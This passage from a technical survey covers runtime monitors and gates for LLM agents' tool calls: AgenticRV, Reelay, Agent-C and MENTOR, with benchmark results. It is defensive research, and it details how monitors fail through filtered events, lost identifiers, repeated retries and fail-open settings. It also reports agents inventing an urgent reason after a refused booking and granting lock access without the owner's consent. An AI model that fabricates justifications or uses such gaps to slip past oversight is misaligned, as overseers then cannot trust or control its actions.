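| | AgentDojo | STAC | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| User messages per run, on average | 1.00 | 2.61 | 7.08 |
| Runs with an approval before the change | 0% | 0.6% | 52.5% |

Kekatos and colleagues counted 1,039 approvals in τ-bench. All of them follow a message in which the agent made no tool call, which suggests that the user was answering a proposal. The count is based on the wording of the messages, so it doesn't show that each approval matched the change that followed. It does show that recorded agent runs can contain approvals if the set-up lets users reply. But τ-bench has no attacks, so nobody can use it to measure detection. Kekatos and colleagues would most like a collection with both τ-bench's conversations and AgentDojo's attack labels.

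None of the three collections used to test detection has real timestamps, so no one can check a rule such as R4 on them. They also don't record what state the system was in before and after a call, or whether an action can be undone. Kekatos and colleagues propose that future collections record twelve fields for every event:

| Fields | What a rule could use them for |
|---|---|
| timestamp | time limits, as in R4 |
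| actor, session_id | who acted, and in which session |
| tool, action, object, recipient | what the call did, and to what or whom |
| approval_id | linking a call to one particular approval, as in R2 |
| state_before, state_after | what the call changed |
| source, trust_domain | where a piece of data came from |

Existing collections record the tool and the action, and some runs also identify the object or the recipient. According to Kekatos and colleagues, the software that runs the agent already has all twelve fields when a tool is called, so recording them would take little extra work. The approval field would still be empty in a collection like AgentDojo, where the user never gets a chance to approve anything.

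### Timed rules on authored logs

Because no collection had timestamps, Kekatos and colleagues wrote their own short logs to try out MFOTL's time limits. MonPoly gave the intended verdict in every case:

| Rule | Allowed | Violation |
|---|---|---|
| Export data only with consent from the last 24 hours | consent 12 hours earlier | consent 48 hours earlier |
| Operate a device at most twice in 6 hours | operations more than 6 hours apart | third operation within 5 hours |
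| Execute a command only with authorisation from the last 8 hours | authorisation 6 hours earlier | authorisation 40 hours earlier |

The first rule combines R4 and R5, and the second relies on MonPoly's ability to count. In a longer log about a building's equipment, MonPoly flagged all six violations and none of the seven permitted actions. In one violation, a compressor started four hours after someone had opened a damper, when the rule allowed three. MonPoly was also correct on 1,400 artificial traces, about half of them violations.

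Kekatos and colleagues wrote these logs and traces to fit the rules, so the perfect scores confirm that MonPoly's operators work as defined but don't measure how many real attacks a timed rule would catch.

In one of R-Judge's 30 records about smart homes, traffic control and phones, an agent gives a dog-walker permanent access to a smart lock without the owner's consent. The generic rules miss this, and the script's list of words that mark an approval includes "grant". A rule that requires consent before permanent access flags the record, but does not flag it if consent appears earlier in the log.

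## An incident-response agent under two monitors

Kekatos and colleagues replayed finished runs, so their monitors could flag a harmful call but not stop it. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) puts monitors in front of an agent's tool calls while the agent is working. Its example agent responds to incidents in a computer system. It assesses the incident, obtains approval, collects diagnostics, saves a checkpoint, applies a destructive fix (the remediation) and sends a report to an outside party. Remediation requires an approval within the last 6 monitor steps and a checkpoint within the last 3.

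Ferrando's software, AgenticRV, takes events from three sources: LangGraph, a framework for building agents as graphs of steps; MCP, a protocol through which agents use external tools; and A2A, a protocol for messages between agents. An adapter for each source converts the events to a common format, and each monitor receives only the events and fields selected for its rule. The monitors can use different logics and verdicts because AgenticRV translates each verdict into a shared vocabulary, such as "permit" and "reject". In the experiments, AgenticRV blocks a call if any monitor rejects it.

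One of the two monitors uses Reelay, the library for past-time rules that Ulus tested. At each step it evaluates

(remediate → (once[≤ 6 steps] approve ∧ once[≤ 3 steps] checkpoint)) ∧ (report → ¬secret)

The other monitor is a short program that reads outgoing reports. It rejects a report if the destination is not on a list of allowed hosts, or if the text contains "INTERNAL_API_KEY=", which stands in for secrets in general. Reelay never receives the text of a report, only a yes/no label, *secret*, that the application assigns. The report monitor receives no history, so it can't check approvals.

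### Counting steps

The Reelay monitor counts one step when AgenticRV holds a tool call for a decision and another when the call completes successfully, so a successful call takes two steps and a blocked call takes one. An approval or checkpoint counts from its completion, but the rule applies to a remediation as soon as the agent requests it.

In the following two runs, the agent collects diagnostics once or twice before it saves the checkpoint.

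| Steps since approval | Permitted run | Blocked run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | approval completes | approval completes |
| 1 | diagnostics requested | diagnostics requested |
| 2 | diagnostics complete | diagnostics complete |
| 3 | checkpoint requested | more diagnostics requested |
| 4 | checkpoint completes | more diagnostics complete |
| 5 | remediation requested, allowed | checkpoint requested |
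| 6 | remediation completes | checkpoint completes |
| 7 | – | remediation requested, blocked |

At the time of the request, the checkpoint is one step old in both runs, but the approval is five steps old in one run and seven in the other. Ferrando's test runs have the same two distances. The limits of 6 and 3 are only test values, and anyone running a real deployment would have to derive their own.

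If an engineer filters out diagnostics because the formula never mentions them, the monitor receives the same sequence from both runs: "approval completes, checkpoint requested, checkpoint completes, remediation requested". The approval is three steps old in each, so the gate allows both remediations. The formula hasn't changed, but its "6 steps" now covers a longer stretch of the agent's work.

The number of steps is also a poor measure of time. If the agent waits two days for a maintenance window after saving the checkpoint, the approval is still only five steps old. An agent that keeps retrying a blocked call can use up the limit within a second, because every attempt counts as a step. A company that wants approvals to be recent needs a limit in minutes and a monitor that reads timestamps, as for R4. A limit in steps restricts how much the agent can do between the approval and the remediation.

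### What a monitor has to receive

With diagnostics filtered out, no monitor could have judged both runs correctly, since it would have received the same events in each. Ferrando states the general condition. Let obs(τ) be what the monitor receives when the history is τ, and let b(τ) be the correct answer for that history. The observation is sufficient if, for all histories τ and τ′ that can occur in the deployment,

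obs(τ) = obs(τ′) implies b(τ) = b(τ′).

An exact monitor can exist only under this condition, because a monitor must give the same answer to two histories that look the same to it. If the condition holds, the correct answer depends only on what the monitor receives, so some function from views to answers is exact. The argument doesn't provide a way to build that function. A filter that inspects each call on its own fails the condition because it sees the same deletion in "approve, delete" and "delete, approve", so it can't tell whether the approval came first.

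As a precaution, a gate can reject every request whose history is ambiguous. In the example with filtered diagnostics, it would then block both remediations, including the legitimate one.

A sufficient view can still leave out a lot. The Reelay monitor doesn't need the manager's credentials if trusted code has already checked them, recorded a yes or no, and linked the approval to the right incident. The agent's statement that someone approved an action is not evidence of approval. AgenticRV checks that a configuration is well formed but not that its observations are sufficient, so a person has to check sufficiency for each rule, and again whenever a filter changes.

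Ferrando's second experiment shows what happens when the incident identifier gets lost. The agent obtains approvals through a local LangGraph tool and sends reports through MCP. Each report needs an approval for the same incident, which is R5 with incidents in place of files. The software keeps a separate Reelay state for each incident. Seven test sequences contain eight requests to send a report, six of them unsafe.

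| What the temporal monitor receives | Unsafe reports sent, of 6 | Safe reports blocked, of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Events from both sources, with incident identifiers | 0 | 0 |
| Events from both sources, without identifiers | 1 | 0 |
| MCP events only, with identifiers | 0 | 2 |

Without identifiers, an approval for incident A followed by a report on incident B looks the same as an approval and a report that both concern A, so the gate lets the report through. Detecting the other five unsafe requests doesn't require the identifier. Two have no approval, although one has a claim of approval in its arguments. The report monitor rejects the other three for their destination or content. With only MCP events, the monitor never receives the approvals, so it blocks both legitimate reports.

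### Missing, repeated and reordered events

Events can also go missing on the way to the monitor. Kauffman, Havelund and Fischmeister (2021), in *What can we monitor over unreliable channels?*, mention the Mars Science Laboratory rover, whose messages arrive out of order and sometimes days late. They study four changes to a trace: losing an event, repeating an event, swapping two neighbouring events, and corruption, which replaces one event with another. A verdict is trustworthy if, whenever the monitor reports it for the changed trace, the original trace has the same verdict.

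Applying this definition to some of the earlier rules gives the following answers for final verdicts:

| Rule | Trustworthy despite losses? | Despite repetitions? | Despite swaps? |
|---|---|---|---|
| G ¬delete | yes | yes | yes |
| F send | yes | yes | yes |
| R1, no deletion before an approval | no | yes | no |
| R2, one deletion per approval | no | no | no |

Losses can't produce a false violation of G ¬delete, because the agent must have made any deletion that reaches the monitor, but they can hide a real violation. Under R1, a lost approval makes a permitted deletion look like a violation, and a lost deletion can make a violation look like compliance. R2 is also sensitive to repetition, because one deletion logged twice looks like two deletions on one approval. Under corruption, none of the four rules has a trustworthy final verdict.

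Kauffman and colleagues call a rule immune to a kind of change if the change never alters its verdict, counting "inconclusive" as a verdict. Only rules that are always inconclusive, such as R3, are immune to loss. The researchers also prove that a rule immune to one change of a given kind is immune to any number of them. If a rule isn't immune, a single change can therefore alter its verdict, so a reliable channel has to prevent such changes completely.

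Engineers can conclude more from a more specific description of the channel. Kauffman and colleagues give the example of a protocol that guarantees delivery of high-priority messages and may drop the rest. If approvals and deletions had high priority, R1 and R2 would be safe, because losing an *other* event doesn't change the state of either machine. The remediation rule would still be at risk, since every lost event makes the last approval look one step more recent.

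A monitor can also allow for errors by checking a different rule from the one its author cares about. *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification* (Ferguson, Logan and Standefer, 2026) develops a logic for finding such substitutes. Suppose the monitor should raise an alarm once an agent has made three deletions, and the channel may corrupt up to two events. If the monitor waits until it has received five deletions, at least three must be real. The paper proves that this is the most sensitive substitute that never raises a false alarm. A guarantee requires lowering the threshold instead, so to be sure that there were fewer than five deletions, the monitor must have received fewer than three.

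Two imperfect logs can together establish more about a run than either can alone. Suppose one log may have swapped at most one pair of neighbouring events, the other may have corrupted at most one event, and both begin with "approve, checkpoint, remediate". A theorem by Ferguson and colleagues then implies that the run began with an approval followed by a checkpoint. The third event remains uncertain because the first log may have swapped it with the fourth while the second log corrupted it.

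When an approval is missing from the record, it is also unclear whether the manager refused or the monitor has no information. Ordinary LTL monitors treat any proposition absent from an event as false. *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information* (Ferrando and Malvone, 2024) discusses a rover that inspects barrels of nuclear waste and may return to base early only if it detects gamma radiation. If the rover returns early and the event contains no gamma reading, an ordinary monitor reports a violation, even if the sensor was broken. Ferrando and Malvone replace each proposition with two, one for "known to be true" and one for "known to be false", so that an event can contain neither. They also group propositions that the monitor can't distinguish. If a camera can't tell a cut in a barrel from a rust stain, for instance, the rewritten rule uses one proposition for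 both.

When a required verdict is unavailable, AgenticRV lets the operator choose whether the gate fails open and permits the call, or fails closed and blocks it. If the monitor misses an event, AgenticRV marks the monitor as out of sync with the run so that its outdated state doesn't silently affect later decisions.

*Mine Locally, Verify Globally* (2026) points out that a channel that only reorders evidence can change verdicts even when every component works. The monitor in *Runtime Verification over Out-of-order Streams* (2019) reconstructs the verdict that the correctly ordered trace would have, and allows for messages that never arrive. The prototype can keep up with hundreds of events a second, or several thousand if the rules have no data values. This approach works well for an audit, but a gate may have to decide before a late approval arrives.

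### Concurrent events with no agreed order

Some events have no meaningful order. Suppose a subagent collects diagnostics while a manager approves a remediation. The log lists these events in sequence, but their order may depend only on network delays. If the log places the two diagnostic steps after the approval instead of before it, the approval looks two steps older, which is enough to block a remediation that would otherwise be permitted.

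In *A Note on Runtime Verification of Concurrent Systems*, Leucker (2025) therefore treats a run as a partial order. The designer lists which pairs of actions are independent. Two logs describe the same run if repeatedly swapping neighbouring independent actions turns one into the other. Leucker writes rules in a version of LTL that cannot distinguish such logs, and builds a monitor that gives them all the same three-valued verdict. If approvals and checkpoints are independent and remediation depends on both, this logic can express "remediate only after an approval and a checkpoint" but not "the approval comes before the checkpoint", because the order of those two actions in the log is arbitrary.

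This approach can produce enormous monitors. No fixed tower of exponentials in the length of the rule bounds the monitor's size, and Leucker argues that this is unavoidable in general. The growth comes from nested "until" operators, so rules with little nesting may still be practical.

If all processes share a clock, timestamps can give the order of events. In *Decentralized Runtime Verification for LTL Properties Using Global Clock*, Dorosty, Faghih and Khamespanah (2019) give each process its own copy of the monitor and let the copies exchange timestamped messages. They prove that their algorithm detects every violation and raises no false alarms, provided that all messages eventually arrive undamaged. Detection can be delayed, however. In one of their examples, the state of the rule changes at time 7 and the monitors detect the change at time 9, so a gate would have to hold the call until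 then.

AgenticRV avoids these questions by sending all events through one central program and treating the order of delivery as the order of the trace. Reconstructing the order of events from several machines is outside its scope.

### Attempts and effects

When a gate blocks a remediation, the agent has attempted it but the system is unchanged. An audit should record the attempt, but a rule about damage applies only to completed calls. Ferrando shows that confusing attempted calls with completed ones can disable an agent.

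A monitor for the rule "the agent never requests an unapproved remediation" might move to a trap state, *Violated*, at the first such request. Blocking the request doesn't undo the violation, because the rule forbids the request itself. If the gate blocks every call while the verdict is "violated", it will block all later calls, including harmless reports and approved remediations. This can be the right policy if one bad request should end the task, but the verdict doesn't show that the later calls are unsafe.

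A recoverable gate checks whether the current request is acceptable given the relevant history. The gate for R2 is recoverable because its machine stays in *Locked* when it refuses a deletion, and the agent can then obtain an approval. The Reelay monitor also evaluates its formula only for the current step, without a G in front, so it can still permit a report after rejecting a remediation. A second monitor can keep a permanent record that an unapproved request occurred.

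Resetting a trapped monitor after each rejection can erase history that the rule still needs. If the agent has an approval and a checkpoint and then tries to send a secret in a report, resetting the monitor after the report is blocked would erase the record of both, and the gate would refuse the next legitimate remediation. If the erased history included a manager's decision to revoke permission, the gate could allow an action it should block.

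### When blocking is enough for prevention

Ferrando proves that a gate keeps a run within the rules under four assumptions. Let L be the set of permitted sequences of completed effects. L contains the empty sequence, and every beginning of a permitted sequence is also permitted. If u is the sequence of effects so far and x is the requested effect, the gate must determine whether ux belongs to L. The assumptions are:

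1. Every effect passes through a gate.
2. The system handles decisions and effects one at a time, so the gate checks x against the actual history u.
3. The gate must reject every x for which ux is outside L, and the system waits for its decision.
4. A rejection, or a failure of the gate, really does stop the call.

The proof is by induction. The run starts with the empty sequence, which is in L. A blocked call leaves u unchanged, and the gate releases a call only if ux is in L. The sequence of completed effects therefore never leaves L.

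Each assumption can fail. A developer may forget to route one tool through AgenticRV. A filter may drop an event that the gate needs, or a gate set to fail open may let a call through when its monitor times out. The second assumption is easy to overlook. An agent with one unused approval under R2 might request two deletions at the same moment. If the gate checks both requests before either deletion completes, it finds the approval unused both times and allows both deletions, although R2 permits only one. To prevent this, the gate has to check and release each call as one indivisible operation.

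Schneider stated similar conditions in 2000, alongside the result that halting a run can enforce only safety rules. The monitor must receive every relevant step, have enough control to stop the program, and be isolated so that the program can't tamper with it. AgenticRV does not isolate its monitor from malicious Python code running in the same process. Halting also can't enforce every safety rule. It can't enforce Schneider's limit on how many seconds anyone waits for a resource, because time continues to pass after the program stops. If the limit is in execution steps, the monitor can enforce it, since a halted program takes no more steps.

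A gate that blocks individual calls but lets the agent continue can't enforce such a limit if it counts steps as AgenticRV does. Blocked attempts also add to the count, which only stops when the run ends, so the agent would eventually pass the limit by trying repeatedly.

Basin, Jugé and colleagues, in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, turn this observation into an exact condition. They divide actions into those the monitor can prevent and those it can only observe, such as a tick of the clock. A monitor can enforce a rule only if every violation becomes certain at an action it can prevent. Their first example forbids logging in within three time units of a failure, which a monitor can enforce by holding back the login. Their second requires a delivery within three time units of each request, which a monitor can't enforce because the violation happens at a tick.

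The same test works for an agent's rules. A remediation rule with time limits in minutes would remain enforceable, because a violation can occur only at a remediation, which the gate can block. The agent's gate can't enforce the rule "Nobody revokes an approval after the remediation", because the manager's decision doesn't pass through the gate. For rules that a finite-state machine can check, Basin and colleagues show that a program can decide whether a rule is enforceable and, if so, construct the gate. No algorithm can decide enforceability in every case for rules written as context-free grammars.

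### What each monitor caught

In the main experiment, Ferrando ran seven fixed sequences of actions through a LangGraph workflow with no language model. The sequences contain 34 tool calls, of which 28 are safe and six unsafe. Each call that gets through leaves an entry in a ledger, so the results don't depend on the monitors' own verdicts. Ferrando repeated the sequences with each monitor alone, with both and with neither:

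| Outcome | No monitor | Reelay alone | Report monitor alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe calls that went through | 6 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Safe calls that the gate refused | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The report monitor missed the two remediations with a missing or stale approval. Reelay missed a report to a forbidden destination and a report whose text contained a secret but which was labelled as having none. Both monitors blocked the other two unsafe requests, which were correctly labelled secret reports. The mislabelled report is another case of an insufficient observation, since no temporal formula could have corrected the label. Ferrando chose the sequences to include failures of each kind, so the perfect result with both monitors shows that they work together, but not how often they would stop a real agent's mistakes.

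Ferrando also compared the Reelay monitor with a separately written program for the same formula. The two agreed on all 5,910 verdicts across the 1,554 possible sequences of one to four events drawn from six kinds. Such short sequences can't contain an approval more than six steps old or a checkpoint more than three steps old, so a second test varied both ages up to and beyond these limits, in 35 combinations. Reelay permitted the remediation exactly when both ages were within their limits.

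A language model, Llama 3.2 with three billion parameters, chose the actions in only four runs. It is very small by current standards, and the workflow offered it only actions that made sense at that point. One run completed safely, two ended with a blocked remediation, and in the fourth the gate permitted the remediation but blocked a report that contained a secret. Each scenario ran only once, so the runs are examples of the gate working with a model and don't show how often a model would make such requests.

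### Cost per call

Ferrando measured the time for one guarded tool call on a laptop-class Apple M3 Pro processor:

| Number of monitors | Mean time per call (µs) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 298 |
| 1 | 574 |
| 2 | 629 |
| 4 | 805 |
| 8 | 1,167 |

The first monitor adds 276 microseconds to a call, and each further one adds about 85 on average. With eight monitors, a call takes just over a millisecond, which is negligible compared with the seconds a language model may take to choose an action. Recording each event in an audit file adds 76 to 86 microseconds.

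However, the monitors in these tests were trivial programs that returned an answer immediately. The times therefore cover AgenticRV's own work of collecting events, passing them on and applying decisions, but not the time that Reelay or the report monitor would need. They also exclude remote monitors and concurrent calls. A monitor that has to contact a remote service would add at least the network delay to every call it checks.

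## Blocking tool calls before they run in Agent-C and MENTOR

Ferrando's Reelay monitor checks whether a call obeys the rules when the agent requests it. A call can pass this check and still leave the agent unable to finish its work within the rules, for example if it locks the outbox before the agent has sent a required report. Before a call runs, Agent-C and MENTOR check whether the agent could still finish within the rules after it, and block it if not. Agent-C, presented in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), sends a formula to a general-purpose solver at every call. MENTOR (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) works out in advance which calls are acceptable at each point and stores the results in a graph.

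### Agent-C's rule language

An event in Agent-C consists of a tool's name, its arguments, its output, and selected facts about the tools' data just before the call, such as who owns an order. Rules combine five templates with "and", "or" and "not":

| Template | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Before(P, Q) | every call to P has an earlier call to Q |
| After(P, Q) | every call to P has a later call to Q |
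| Seq(P, Q) | a call to P occurs, and a call to Q occurs later |
| Forall(P) | every call to P meets a given condition |
| Exists(P) | at least one call to P meets a given condition |

The first three can also include conditions on the two calls. For instance, R5 is Before(delete(o), approve(o′)) with the condition o = o′. A run that contains neither call satisfies Before but violates Seq.

Each template relates at most two calls, which is too few for R2, which restricts what happens between two deletions. If calls have no arguments, the runs "approve, delete, approve, delete" and "approve, delete, delete, approve, delete" satisfy exactly the same templates, but only the first obeys R2. Agent-C can express the rule if each deletion includes the number of the approval it uses. Every deletion then needs an earlier approval with the same number, and no two deletions may share a number.

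Kamath and colleagues take their main example from the retail tasks of τ-bench, where the agent must identify a customer before doing anything else. A customer called Sofia Li wants to return a camera. The rule for reading orders is that every call to get_order_details must follow a successful call to find_user_id_by_email that returned the ID of the order's owner. Agent-C translates it into first-order logic, with t and t′ as positions in the trace:

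∀t (tool(t) = get_order_details → ∃t′ < t (tool(t′) = find_user_id_by_email ∧ output(t′) ≠ error ∧ output(t′) = owner(t)))

Here owner(t) is the owner of the order that the agent requests at position t. The full rule also requires the order to exist.

### One solver query per call

Agent-C uses Z3, a solver for satisfiability modulo theories (SMT). An SMT solver searches for values that make a formula true, and the formula can include numbers and text as well as logic. For each proposed call, Agent-C builds a formula that is true only if the rules hold, all events so far are as described, and the proposed call is the next event. The formula leaves all later events open. If Z3 finds a way to fill them in, at least one continuation obeys the rules, and Agent-C allows the call. Otherwise, Agent-C rejects it.

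| Proposed call | Trace so far | Result |
|---|---|---|
| read Sofia's order | empty | rejected |
| look up Sofia by email | empty | runs, returns Sofia's ID |
| read Sofia's order | Sofia identified | runs |
| read another customer's order | Sofia identified | rejected |

The rule requires the lookup to come first, so no later event can make either rejected call comply. Kamath and colleagues gave the same task to an agent guarded by DynaGuard, a language model that judges each call against a written policy. That agent immediately read the order and disclosed its details.

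The query also detects conflicts between rules. With the outbox rule written as Exists(send) ∧ ¬Seq(lock, send), Agent-C rejects a lock that comes before any send, because the rule requires a send but forbids one after a lock.

Two further conditions make every run finite. A special end event must occur at some position, and only end events may follow it. Under a rule such as "every opened file is later closed", the agent may open a file because the solver can add a closing before the end. When the language model writes a final answer instead of a tool call, Agent-C runs the query once more with the end event as the next event. If a file is still open, the query fails and the session ends in an error state, but the file stays open.

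### Regenerating a rejected call

Agent-C's response to a rejected call depends on its access to the model. With an open-weight model, it can discard the call's tokens and resample from the start of the tool's name, with a penalty on the earlier choice. Commercial providers do not expose the probabilities this requires, so for their models Agent-C resends the whole prompt. After a fixed number of failed attempts, it records an error message that the model can read before its next attempt.

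Kamath and colleagues compared discarding tokens with repeated prompting on Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model. On retail tasks, discarding tokens wasted 18 output tokens per request to the model, compared with 257 for repeated prompting. Task success was 42.1% with discarding and 36.5% with repeated prompting. Both methods conformed to the rules 100% of the time, because only calls that pass the query can run.

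### MENTOR's game between agent and tools

MENTOR starts from a procedural manual, such as a company's travel rules. In the running example of Anand and colleagues, a user asks for a business-class trip from Toronto to Chicago. Three rules apply:

- P1: the agent must check the distance before any booking.
- P2: it may not book a flight for a distance under 500 km.
- P3: it may book business class only for an urgent reason and if no economy seat is available.

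The first two are LTL formulas, interpreted on finite traces and tracked separately for each route. P1 is ¬(book_train ∨ book_flight) W check_distance, which has the same form as R1. P2 is G(short → G ¬book_flight), where *short* means the check returned less than 500 km. An agent could obey both by checking the distance and then doing nothing, so a third formula, F(train_booked ∨ flight_booked), requires a successful booking. Anand and colleagues call such a requirement an open duty while it applies and the agent has not yet fulfilled it.

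MENTOR compiles these formulas into a game on a finite graph. The agent moves by choosing a tool call, and its environment moves by choosing the result. Each position represents what the rest of the run must satisfy, as in formula progression. Before any run starts, an algorithm marks the *unsafe* and *progressing* calls at each position where the agent moves. An unsafe call breaks a rule immediately or makes a later violation unavoidable, and a progressing call advances an open duty.

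| Position | Unsafe calls | Progressing calls |
|---|---|---|
| Distance unknown | book_train, book_flight, done | check_distance |
| Under 500 km | book_flight, done | book_train |
| 500 km or more | done | book_train, book_flight |
| Booking confirmed, 500 km or more | none | done |

The agent uses the call *done* to end its work, so MENTOR can refuse it like any other call. The agent may also make calls that are neither unsafe nor progressing, such as checking the distance again, but MENTOR then adds a reminder of the open duties to the result. In the example, the run goes as follows:

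| Step | Proposed call | MENTOR's response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | book_train | blocks it under P1, suggests check_distance |
| 2 | book_flight | blocks it under P1 |
| 3 | check_distance | runs it, and the result is 700 km |
| 4 | book_flight in business class | blocks it under P3, suggests economy |
| 5 | book_flight in economy class | runs it, and the booking succeeds |

The graph contains only tools and results, so it does not account for step 4, where book_flight is a progressing call. P3 is a separate condition on the call's arguments. MENTOR first determines from the history whether business class is justified, as a fixed yes or no, and then evaluates P3 on the proposed values. If P3 fails, Z3 searches for values that satisfy it, which produces the suggestion of economy class.

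Some of the relevant facts are in ordinary language, so a second language model, the labeler, turns the user's request into a structured event with the fields "business" and "urgent = false". It also gives each free-text tool result a label from a fixed list. Agents without a gate often invented an urgent business need after the booking tool had rejected business class. MENTOR takes the reason from the user's request, so an invented reason has no effect.

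MENTOR can deliver its decisions in two ways. The prompt shield returns text that names the broken rule and suggests a call. The token shield also changes the model's output probabilities, zeroing those of tokens that lead only to unsafe tools and raising those of tokens for calls that make progress. The token shield needs an open-weight model, but it helps agents that don't follow the suggestions. In one task, Llama 3.1 8B had to check an inventory before giving food to a patient. With the prompt shield, it repeated the blocked call despite the suggestion and never treated the patient. With the token shield, it checked the inventory and completed the treatment.

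In the main tests, MENTOR stopped refusing *done* after 25 calls, so a run could still end with a duty unmet.

### Two meanings of "can still comply"

Agent-C allows a call if at least one continuation obeys the rules, where the solver may choose both the agent's calls and the tools' results. If the problem were instead treated as a game, the agent would control only its calls and would have to obey the rules whatever results the tools returned.

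Suppose a company adds the rule that anyone who books a hotel must also book a flight, and that a flight can be booked only after a distance check returns at least 500 km. The agent proposes to book the hotel first. Agent-C allows this because the check could return 700 km. In the game, the check could also return 300 km, and the agent would then be required to book a flight that the rules forbid. Booking the hotel is therefore unsafe until the agent has checked the distance. Agent-C does not detect the problem even after a result of 300 km, because the rules allow for a second check that returns 700 km.

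The game is more cautious, so it blocks an early hotel booking even on routes where the flight would have been allowed. Taken strictly, it would also make the original travel task unwinnable, because a booking tool could fail every time and no strategy guarantees a booking. MENTOR's graph nevertheless treats the booking duty as achievable, and Anand and colleagues do not state what they assume about repeated failures. In one place they also define a safe call as one after which a compliant complete run still exists, which is Agent-C's criterion. It is therefore unclear how cautious MENTOR is in such cases.

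Agent-C handles arguments better because its single query checks both the order of calls and their argument values. MENTOR's graph doesn't include those values. If economy seats are sold out and the traveller has no urgent reason, the graph still marks book_flight as progressing, even though the argument check blocks business class and an economy booking will fail.

### Rules with arithmetic

Looking ahead is much harder when rules compare numbers from different events. In *Monitoring Arithmetic Temporal Properties on Finite Traces*, Felli, Montali and colleagues add linear arithmetic to finite-trace LTL and write x′ for the value of x at the next event. In their online auction example, p′ > p means the next bid is higher. They prove that no algorithm can compute the correct verdict for every rule of this kind.

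The proof uses two-counter machines, whose finite programs can add one to either of two counters, subtract one, and test for zero. No algorithm can decide for every such machine whether it ever reaches a given instruction. But a rule can describe the machine's steps with conditions such as x′ = x + 1 and y′ = y, and require the run to reach that instruction. Some trace satisfies this rule if and only if the machine reaches the instruction. A monitor that could always determine whether a rule can still be satisfied could therefore decide this for every machine, which is impossible.

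The difficulty disappears if each condition concerns a single event, as in "no refund exceeds $500", because the condition is then true or false at an event and a monitor can treat it as an ordinary proposition.

A monitor can also handle some rules that compare events. Suppose an agent controls the number of servers, which must never decrease and must be exactly 2 at some point. If the number goes from 0 to 1 to 3, the rule can still be satisfied after 0 and after 1, but not after 3. A finite-state machine for the rule is in the same state all three times, so the monitor must also check that the latest value is at most 2 to determine whether the rule can still be satisfied.

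Felli and colleagues compute such conditions in advance. They follow the machine's possible paths and, for each one, write a formula that relates the value at the end to the value x₀ at the start. If only finitely many different formulas arise, under a suitable notion of equivalence, the rule has a *finite summary*. The computation then ends, and the monitor has a condition for every state. If a rule requires a value to rise by exactly one at each event and eventually equal 5, the computation never ends, because it keeps producing new formulas such as x = x₀ + 1 and x = x₀ + 2. A finite summary is sufficient for monitoring but not necessary. This last rule is easy to monitor by hand, because it can still be satisfied as long as the value has not passed 5.

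Monitoring is always possible for several practical classes of rules. One contains rules that only compare variables with each other or with constants. Another contains rules about remainders, which are useful for calendars. A third allows any linear arithmetic as long as each value depends on a limited number of earlier ones.

Agent-C's language goes beyond these classes because it includes multiplication of whole numbers. No algorithm can determine, for every equation with such products, whether a solution exists, so Z3 may reach Agent-C's two-minute limit without an answer. In the published algorithm, a call runs only if Z3 returns "satisfiable". An undecided query therefore never lets a forbidden call through, though it can block a harmless one.

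MENTOR avoids the problem by replacing everything that depends on the history with fixed values before it checks a call's arguments. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) takes a similar approach in a gate called ContrAgent, which keeps counters outside its finite-state machines and turns each comparison into a yes/no fact at every event. Both systems therefore lose some early detection. If an agent has a budget of $1,000 and must book a flight that costs at least $400, either gate allows a $700 hotel and then blocks the flight.

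### What each check costs

Agent-C's formula grows with the run because it describes every past event. Z3 can reuse work from earlier queries, but the check still depends on the length of the trace. MENTOR does most of its work before the run, then follows one edge of the graph for each call and one for each result. It also has to keep a history, because its argument conditions can refer to earlier events, for example by counting them or finding the latest. MENTOR checks concrete arguments without a solver and uses one only to find repaired values.

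Neither team reports how long the checks alone take. Kamath and colleagues measured whole tasks with Qwen3-32B on four Nvidia H100 processors. An ordinary task took 480 seconds on average with Agent-C and 333 seconds without a guard, an increase of 44%. The difference includes the time for regenerated calls and any extra steps the agent took because of the rules, so it does not measure the solver's time alone.

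Anand and colleagues give the time per proposed call. For Gemma 4, a small open-weight model, the figures on their Operations tasks, which concern company procedures such as installing software, were:

| Guard | Seconds per proposed call |
|---|---|
| None | 0.64 |
| AgentSpec | 0.64 |
| MENTOR, prompt shield | 0.75 |
| MENTOR, token shield | 0.99 |
| DynaGuard | 2.63 |
| Progent | 34.47 |

Runs can also get longer. On retail tasks, Gemma 4 proposed 2.6 calls per task without a guard and 5.2 with the prompt shield, partly because MENTOR prevented it from stopping early. Labeling with GPT-4.1 costs between 0.3 and 1.2 US cents per task.

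A gate can be far faster if it uses formula progression without full satisfiability checks. ContrAgent works this way, and it added 0.16 milliseconds per call when Xiao and colleagues replayed AgentDojo runs on a laptop. This method keeps the computation per event independent of the trace's length, but it can report some violations late.

### Agent-C's results

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on 165 ordinary τ-bench tasks, 115 retail and 50 airline. They added 34 adversarial tasks in which a simulated customer asks for something forbidden, such as cancelling another person's booking. A run conforms if it breaks none of the specified policies. Task success also requires the correct result and is reported below for the ordinary tasks only.

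| Model | Conformance alone | With Agent-C | Success alone | With Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.4% | 100% | 66.1% | 69.3% |
| GPT-5 | 83.7% | 100% | 61.0% | 64.3% |

The success figures come from the conference abstract of *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* and match the detailed results. The abstract of the December 2025 version gives higher figures, such as 75.2% for Sonnet with Agent-C, which do not follow from that version's tables.

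Both models date from 2025, and stronger ones have since replaced them. Much of Sonnet's gap came from the adversarial tasks. Without a guard, both models' runs conformed on 86% of the ordinary tasks, but Sonnet's conformed on only 12 of the 34 adversarial tasks (35%), compared with about 75% for GPT-5.

The open-weight model Qwen3-32B gained more. Kamath and colleagues also compared Agent-C with AgentSpec, in which people write rules that combine a trigger, conditions and a response such as blocking the call.

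| Guard on Qwen3-32B | Retail conformance | Retail success | Airline conformance | Airline success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 25.5% | 35.3% | 17.3% |
| DynaGuard | 77.1% | 9.6% | 69.4% | 17.0% |
| AgentSpec | 84.1% | 37.4% | 79.3% | 38.7% |
| Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% | 100% | 35.8% |

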